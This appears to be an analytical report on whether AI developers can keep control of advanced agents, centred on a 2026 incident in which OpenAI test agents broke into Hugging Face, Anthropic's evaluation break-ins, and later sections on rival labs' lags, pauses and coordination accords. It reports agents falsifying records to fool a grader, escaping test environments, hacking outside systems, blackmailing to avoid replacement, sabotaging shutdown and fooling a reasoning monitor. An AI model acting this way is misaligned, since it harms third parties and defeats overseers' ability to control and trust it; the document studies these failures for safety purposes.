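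The agents' behaviour only partly fits Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that AI systems will seek resources and avoid being switched off. The agents collected passwords and access with only a vague idea of how these would help. But some ran experiments that would probably end their run or ruin their chance of passing, so that other agents could learn from the result. Many of these agents expected to fail anyway and had little to lose, so their experiments don't refute the argument, though they do suggest that a group of agents can be dangerous even if its members do little to avoid being switched off.

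At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions to fool the automatic grader, and about 7% managed it in small experiments. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide their actions from people, but false records would also mislead any person who relied on them.

OpenAI missed several warnings. One of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board in late May. An alert on June 27 led staff to a similar test, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared software system. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the old message board, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Agents had a new board running the next day. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and announced on July 16 that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that the attackers were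 probably its own agents.

By then, the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and taken passwords, some private data and four private collections of code. They had also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies and taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed another incident the day before it admitted its part in the attack, in which another unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

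To explain this behavior, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training. It found that agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for shortcuts, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time but had no proper way to set it. It took full control of the machine, changed the time and got its reward. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents on shared tasks, and believes this habit spread to tasks they should have done alone. The agent that ran past the coin in Langosco and colleagues' video game had a similar problem, because its training also rewarded a result it could reach in more than one way.

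OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot". The attack was a failure of compliance, since the agents did something OpenAI didn't intend and mostly knew it, but they were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* likewise describes the agents as pursuing an assigned goal far beyond what the researchers intended.

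The investigation has some weaknesses. The scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They didn't catch the model lying, but they say they can't rule out that it did.

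### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September, after scanning 481 million transcripts, Anthropic published a longer assessment that included a fourth case. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. As The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, none of the models decided to break out of the test environment.

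In all four cases, a single model was looking for a flag and couldn't find it where it was supposed to be:

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.
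- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up. The command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's computer.

These cases were less severe than the attack on Hugging Face. The models didn't work together or try to hide what they had done. In July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to operational failures than alignment failures because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it changed its mind and admitted it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

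It had read the models' reasoning more closely and had also rerun the first three cases from partway through, sometimes after changing what the models could see. Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's website in 69% of unaltered reruns. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference. The rate fell to 23% when the website displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. It fell to zero when the operator told the model directly that access was prohibited. Opus 4.7 apparently assumed it had permission until told otherwise, which is careless but fairly easy to correct.

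Mythos 5's behaviour was more worrying. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but not much less likely to go ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the same evidence as real when they saw it piece by piece, without the rest of the task. The model was evidently able to interpret the evidence, but did so poorly when the correct interpretation would have meant giving up on the task.

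When Anthropic reran the research model from the moment it had backed off, the model backed off again only about 5% of the time. Its original decision to stop therefore looks less reassuring than it did in July, when Anthropic cited it as a sign that newer models might behave better.

Anthropic also gave newer models the transcripts up to just before the harmful step and checked whether they would take it. The table shows how often each model did not take that step.

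| Incident | Model responsible | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booby-trapped package | 23% | 100% | about 85% |
| Break-in at an unrelated company | near 0% | near 0% | about 75% |
| Attack on a company with a similar name | 17% | about 48% | about 82% |

The newer models mostly did better, though Opus 5 did no better in the second case. This test covered only one step in the middle of another model's work, so Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and let each model work through it from the start. In the simulation, the only way to find the flag was to break the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they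 would have done on the real internet.

### Earlier experiments, and agents in groups

Researchers had seen disobedience in artificial settings before 2026. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model that managed a company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't end it.

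Later models did much better on this test, perhaps partly because they detected that it was a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety, described almost no such behaviour. But the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to detecting tests, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

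In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether AI models would allow a shutdown. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut their computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

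Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. They told the models that the shutdown took priority, and the sabotage stopped. This confusion explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it. In a later paper, Palisade reported that several newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly told not to interfere.

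The models in these experiments worked alone, and a group may behave worse because its members can encourage each other to misbehave. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents took other agents' actions as a reason to join in. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

Some agents that found exposed passwords decided that reporting them wasn't their job, and others reported problems only to the message board. This weakens the case for having AI systems supervise each other, at least when the supervisors are copies of the same model and can talk to the systems they watch.

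### Evidence that AI systems obey

More than a billion people use AI, and almost none of them have had it resist their control. Models routinely write software, answer customers and search company files, and their failures are usually mistakes rather than disobedience. If current systems had a strong general tendency to disobey, somebody would have noticed by now.

Formal assessments also find a low risk of disaster from current models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR later broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was low, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. But METR worried that the model might behave better when it knew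 it was being tested, and that Anthropic might have missed some misbehaviour. The second worry was justified, because Anthropic did not discover until August 2026 that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outsider's system that January. The overall conclusion may still be right, since one break-in is much less serious than a catastrophe.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards had described milder versions of the same faults. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then found reasons to do it, and Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' passwords. But Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of anything as severe as the Mythos 5 incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against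 their developers' or users' intentions.

These cases are compatible with near-perfect obedience in everyday use. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in only six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But when a task left Mythos 5 no legitimate way to succeed, the model did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs.

Suppose an agent breaks the rules 30% of the time when it can't complete a task by permitted means but could by forbidden ones, and that one task in 100,000 is like this. The agent will break the rules about three times per million tasks, so nearly every customer will find it obedient. A company that runs ten million tasks a day will still have about 30 violations a day. More use by ordinary customers is therefore weak evidence about how the agent behaves in the rare tasks that matter most for control, though it is good evidence about the average task.

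Safeguards can greatly lower the rate. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its coding product could cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps it checked. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that owners can control AI systems without first perfecting the systems' goals. But the companies did not use those safeguards in their own tests, where the newest models run before customers have access to them.

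### Contrived tests, role-play and confusion

Critics often call these experiments contrived. That is a fair criticism of the blackmail scenario, in which the model happens to learn a damaging secret just before it is due to be replaced and has few other ways to prevent that. The scenario shows what a model can do under pressure, but it provides very little evidence of how often a model would do it in real use.

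That criticism applies less to the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody designed it as a test of obedience and the victim was real. OpenAI still describes the attack as an outlier that required a rare combination of events: impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led agents astray. But owners want persistent agents that can cooperate, and they will sometimes give them impossible tasks by mistake. The agents' task may be less typical, because it was to hack something. Anthropic thinks its own models would be unlikely to behave as these agents did unless somebody had told them to conduct a cyberattack.

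Alternatively, the models may be playing a part. They have learned from a huge amount of fiction, including many stories about rebellious AI, and a model in an obviously dramatic situation may simply continue the story. This could explain some of the blackmail. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with about 7% when it wrote that it was a test. One would expect the opposite if it had resorted to blackmail only because it thought nothing was at stake.

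On the message board, agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", so they may have been imitating something they had read. Whether they were role-playing made no difference to Hugging Face, but it matters to an owner, mainly because role-play might be easier to prevent than a settled desire to break the rules.

Confusion is the best explanation for many of the milder results. It explains much of Palisade's first experiment and most of what Opus 4.7 did, and clearer instructions largely fixed the behaviour in both cases. It doesn't explain the agents that wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and then carried on. Mythos 5 falls somewhere in between, because it reported being confused but the confusion always worked in favour of finishing the task.

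A chain of thought is also an imperfect guide to what a model believes, as Anthropic found when it had to revise its July report. That caution applies to the agents that admitted they were exceeding their instructions, but their actions matched their words, and hundreds of agents behaved similarly. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that some current agents will knowingly break the rules when their task is hard enough and they can see a way around it.

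There is much less evidence for the kind of revolt that Coxon and others fear. None of these systems showed a goal of its own that lasted from one task to the next. Nobody ordered the agents attacking Hugging Face to stop, so we don't know whether they would have refused. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of those still running just noted that their passwords no longer worked, and waited.

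### How much this says about stronger systems

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but worries that a group of more capable agents with the same faults could do far more. In September, he feared that within six to twelve months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The exact forecast is speculative, but the basic point is sound, since the agents did not do more harm partly because they weren't capable enough, and the next ones will be more capable.

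Mythos 5.1 is at least as advanced as Mythos 5 but behaved much better in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate from that training. These results are evidence that developers can improve obedience while making models more capable, as Amodei hopes. But even after a fall from 80% to 30%, the rate is too high for any owner to accept in a system that might do serious damage.

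Obedience will also become harder to measure if models get better at recognising tests. The investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because the agents wrote their plans down in plain language and made little effort to deceive people. A more capable system might not write its plans down so plainly, and might try harder to deceive. Anthropic has already found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

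The incident is even weaker evidence about Bostrom's treacherous turn. A system that was waiting until it was strong enough to win would not have given itself away by attacking Hugging Face in July. These agents cheated at the first opportunity, which suggests that they weren't waiting, though a later system might. For now, openly misbehaving models are useful to researchers, and Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

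An owner should raise its estimate of the danger more if it thinks today's cheating and a future revolt have the same cause. Suppose it first estimated a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence, like the leaders in Katzke and Futerman's example. If it thinks an attack like this one was twice as likely in a world where control will eventually fail as in one where it will hold, it should raise its estimate to about 18%. If it thinks such attacks were equally likely in both worlds, because they come from badly designed tests and rewards that developers will fix, it should stay at 10%. The first view seems more plausible, since for both today's systems and future ones, training rewards what a system appears to achieve and leaves its owner unsure what the system is trying to do. But nobody has a good way to measure how much more likely the attack was in a world where control will fail.

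### What would change people's minds

People who expect owners to keep control should worry more if a similar attack happened during ordinary work with all the usual safeguards on. They should worry even more if agents kept going after a clear order to stop, or hid their actions from people as carefully as these agents tried to hide them from a grader. Their view would also be weaker if rates of rule-breaking stopped falling, or rose, as developers trained more capable models.

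People who expect owners to lose control are harder to reassure, because a deceptive system would also pass its tests. Good results should still make them less worried if the models couldn't tell the tests from real work. For example, developers could occasionally give agents an impossible task during a routine job, leave a forbidden shortcut open, and see whether the agents stop and tell someone. If a few thousand agents did so, including agents working in groups, that would be much better evidence than another billion satisfactory conversations.

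Better tools for looking inside models could persuade both sides. In Anthropic's investigation, such tools found only weak signs that Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state. If researchers could use them to predict which models would break the rules, owners could rely less on catching violations as they happen. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened, which should help show whether they were isolated accidents or part of a wider pattern.

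## How close the rivals are, and what one builder's restraint changes

The attack on Hugging Face might lead an owner to stop building for a while. How much that would help depends partly on how soon someone else would build the same system. Stopping gains very little time if the nearest rival is three weeks behind, but safety researchers could do a lot with the delay if that rival is three years behind.

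### The gaps in late 2026

The leading American companies are only weeks apart. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in a later issue that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by early November.

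Epoch AI also calculates that downloadable models have trailed by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January, so a month equals about two points. At that rate, Google was six weeks behind in October and Anthropic was two and a half months ahead in early November. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts the two companies' models together at the top of the index. A lead can disappear this quickly because a rival's next model may be almost finished when the leader's comes out.

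Who is ahead also depends on the test. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and biology. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found the previous Astra ahead of Anthropic's best model in math and behind it in software engineering.

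The next group of rivals makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer has published the numbers the model learned in training. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

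A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Trends in the lag are also a poor guide. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended a trend line to forecast that open models would catch up completely on December 3, 2026, but Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, so that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. In April, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every extra 200 points triples the odds of success, so if GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving a task, DeepSeek's model should have about a 42% chance. The overall ability of DeepSeek's model was close to that of GPT-5,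 which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was only about two months.

The difference seems to come largely from which tests are public. On a public test of software engineering, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On one that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds the same pattern. Developers may train their models with the public tests in mind, or the questions may leak into the training data. Raschka's 93 days could therefore be too short. He also points out that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

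| Who is behind | Measure | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, October 2026 | Epoch's index, converted to time | about 6 weeks |
| Best Chinese open model, December 2026 | General index (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open model, December 2026 | The same | 177 days |
| Open models, average since January 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 months |
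| Open models | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Open models | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The best open models are Chinese, so most of these figures also give a rough idea of the gap between the two countries. That gap varies a lot by subject. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it claimed the model matched the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But in a test of hacking ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

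By the autumn, GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, had narrowed that gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the leading American models from six to seven months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warns that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in hacking. Its main evidence is that GLM-5.3 roughly matched an American model from five months earlier, which is close to Barry's estimate.

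### Why a follower's lag is not the delay

These lags don't measure the delay that a leader would cause by stopping, because followers don't work independently at a steady speed. They learn from leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff and seeing which ideas are worth the money. They can also distil a leader's model, which means training their own on its answers. The House committee says that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this on a large scale. The committee has a political interest in describing Chinese progress as theft, but distillation is cheap and well known, so some of the progress probably depends on it. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons why the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

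Suppose the leader has a score of 174, everyone gains two points a month, and capability becomes dangerous at 186. The leader would reach that level in six months. The table shows what happens if the leader stops today.

| Nearest rival still building | Dangerous level reached after | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At 171, and unaffected | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |
| At 171, and 20% faster with the leader's staff and chips | 6.3 months | about a week |
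| At 171, and 10% slower once it passes 174 | 8.2 months | 2.2 months |
| At 166, and unaffected | 10 months | 4 months |
| At 166, and half as fast once it passes 174 | 16 months | 10 months |

The delay equals the rival's lag only for the two independent rivals. The distant follower in the last row depends heavily on copying, so it slows down when it has nobody left to copy, and the delay is far longer than its four-month lag. A close rival that inherits the leader's engineers and computers almost eliminates the delay.

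The closest rivals are other American companies, so if only one company stopped, its situation would resemble one of the first three rows. The last two rows would apply only if all the leading American companies stopped. A Chinese company would then have to work out further advances itself, with much less computing power for experiments. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

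### What China's government wants

A Chinese company's behaviour after catching up would depend partly on its government, and people disagree about what that government wants. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

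China's published plans mostly fit this view. The State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets targets for adoption, with AI devices and agents in widespread use by 2027. Even the House committee, which is deeply suspicious of Beijing, mainly describes an effort to spread Chinese AI and make other countries depend on it. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committee describes America as "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" and China as copying.

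*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) assumes that competition between the two countries will probably intensify as AGI approaches. The Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing to develop more powerful models while voicing concern about them. Neither is strong evidence of a race to build superintelligence, since a government can want better models for its factories and army without wanting superintelligence.

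Better evidence for a race comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going on to superintelligence. The House committee reports that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses. A government that funds such companies could end up in the race without deciding to join it. The committee also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models, which would weaken Rendall and colleagues' argument based on the lack of controls.

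Public evidence suggests that China's main aim for now is to spread AI through its economy. That does little to reassure an American company worried about being overtaken next year, because Chinese developers will keep following the leaders either way. It matters more if the leaders stop, because a government that mostly wants cheap, useful AI has less reason to pay for the difficult work of going first. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States already was.

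### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its work. On August 18, a month after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks. Axios reported the decision at the time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two weeks later.

The next pause went further. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On September 30, while that pause was still in effect, Google gave partners early access to Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI described its fixes in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

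At two points a month, even a complete stop for eleven days would set a company back only about 0.7 points on Epoch's index. Three weeks after the pause ended, GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Some of the setback may appear later, in models that OpenAI was still training, and the company presumably paid for idle computers. But the pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for a week or two without falling behind. They don't show how much a six-month pause would set a company back, and they gave the rest of the world hardly any extra time.

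### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, but held it back from general sale. The model could develop a complete, working attack on software on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

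Anthropic restricted access but kept developing its models. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. So it gave up about two months of ordinary sales, which must have cost it some revenue, but its valuation nearly doubled over the following five months.

OpenAI was already close behind. Its GPT-5.5, also from April, scored 162 on the hacking version of Epoch's index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, reached 160 by September. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. In a test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

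Defenders therefore had about five months before a comparable model was available to anyone. Anthropic's restriction doesn't account for all of that time, because Z.ai would have needed time to catch up anyway. The restriction did keep attackers from using Mythos Preview itself in the meantime. It may also have kept Z.ai from distilling the model, but for two months at most, because Fable 5 was on sale after that.

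In 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. Two researchers at Brown University published their own copy after six months.

### Earlier technologies

In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish experiments that might show how to build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and that one refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Within days of the group's April paper, German physicists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives. But in 1940, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists got a misleading result from impure graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, which probably slowed them down.

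AI is similar in that a follower may depend on a leader's results, so a leader that keeps them private can delay the follower by more than its apparent lag. But silence can also give a secret away, as it did in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge a bomb programme. AI companies would find it even harder to hide what AI can do, because they make their money by selling it.

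Biologists had more success in 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following February. The researchers were few, knew each other and depended on the same public funders, and no industry was yet waiting to sell the results. AI also has few leading builders, but they have investors to repay. Berg's group also asked for a few months and precautions, which is closer to OpenAI's pauses than to giving up superintelligence.

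The United States dropped out of the race to build a supersonic airliner in 1971, when Congress stopped funding the American project, although supporters warned that Europe and the Soviet Union would build one anyway. Both did, but only two airlines bought Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the Soviet version carried passengers for less than a year. The supporters were right that others would build one, but that was still a bad reason for the United States to do so. The comparison with AI is weaker commercially, since AI already earns a great deal of money. It is also weaker on danger, because staying out of the supersonic race kept Americans safe from a Concorde crash, whereas staying out of the AI race could not protect anyone from an uncontrolled superintelligence.

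### How much delay one builder could cause

If a company that isn't in the lead stops, it delays the leader very little. If the leader stops, the immediate delay is at most its lead over the next company, which in late 2026 has varied between nothing and about two and a half months. Losing a major competitor might also slow the others down, because they would have less to copy and less to fear. If they became 5% slower, a system two years away would arrive about five weeks later, and if they became 10% slower, almost three months later. These percentages are guesses, and rivals could instead speed up if they hired the company's staff and rented its computers.

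A reasonable estimate is therefore that one leading American company's restraint would delay the system by between almost nothing and about five months, with the lower half of that range more likely. The company's leaders are mostly right that somebody else would build it soon. That claim would be much weaker for the American industry as a whole, because its nearest foreign rivals are three to nine months behind and partly depend on it, but no single company can decide for the whole industry.

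A delay of a few months can still help if someone can use the time. The defenders who received Mythos Preview knew which software to search and could start repairing it at once. Nobody has a comparable list of repairs that would make superintelligence safe, so a company that held back for the same five months would give researchers more time, but they might not finish their work before it ran out.

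## Whether rivals can agree to slow down and check each other

When one leading company stops, the others keep going, and the world gains a few months at most. If they all slowed down together, the delay could be much longer, and no company would have to give up its place in the race. In 2026, employees, chief executives and two governments took steps towards an agreement to slow down, but none obliges anyone to do so.

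### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 people who worked for competing companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which would make a slowdown possible later, rather than asking anyone to slow down now.

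John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge, meaning that people who see a need to coordinate would know that others see it too. That helps in a trust dilemma, where owners race only because they distrust each other. But most of the signatories don't decide how fast their companies develop AI.

On September 12, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

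- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders lasting access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

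The only binding commitment was Anthropic's promise to take the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Now he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

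Rivals of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei replied to his call for a slowdown within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁*). That was the only specific safety promise in these replies, and nobody who replied specified a pace.

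Two weeks later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, although some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

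EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what happens after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the American government couldn't have explained the attack during those nine days, however good its hotline was. An OpenAI model had already entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June. Governments have agreed before on which accidents a state must report. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they agreed on a convention that requires a state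 to report a nuclear accident if the radiation could cross a border and matter for safety in another country.

The day after the two governments announced the channel, Trump rejected working with China on AI. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". Under this position, the United States could still share warnings about accidents, but it could not agree to slow down.

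On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies building the most advanced models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
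- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished job. The accord doesn't limit speed, so a company could keep all four promises and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build their own models, didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

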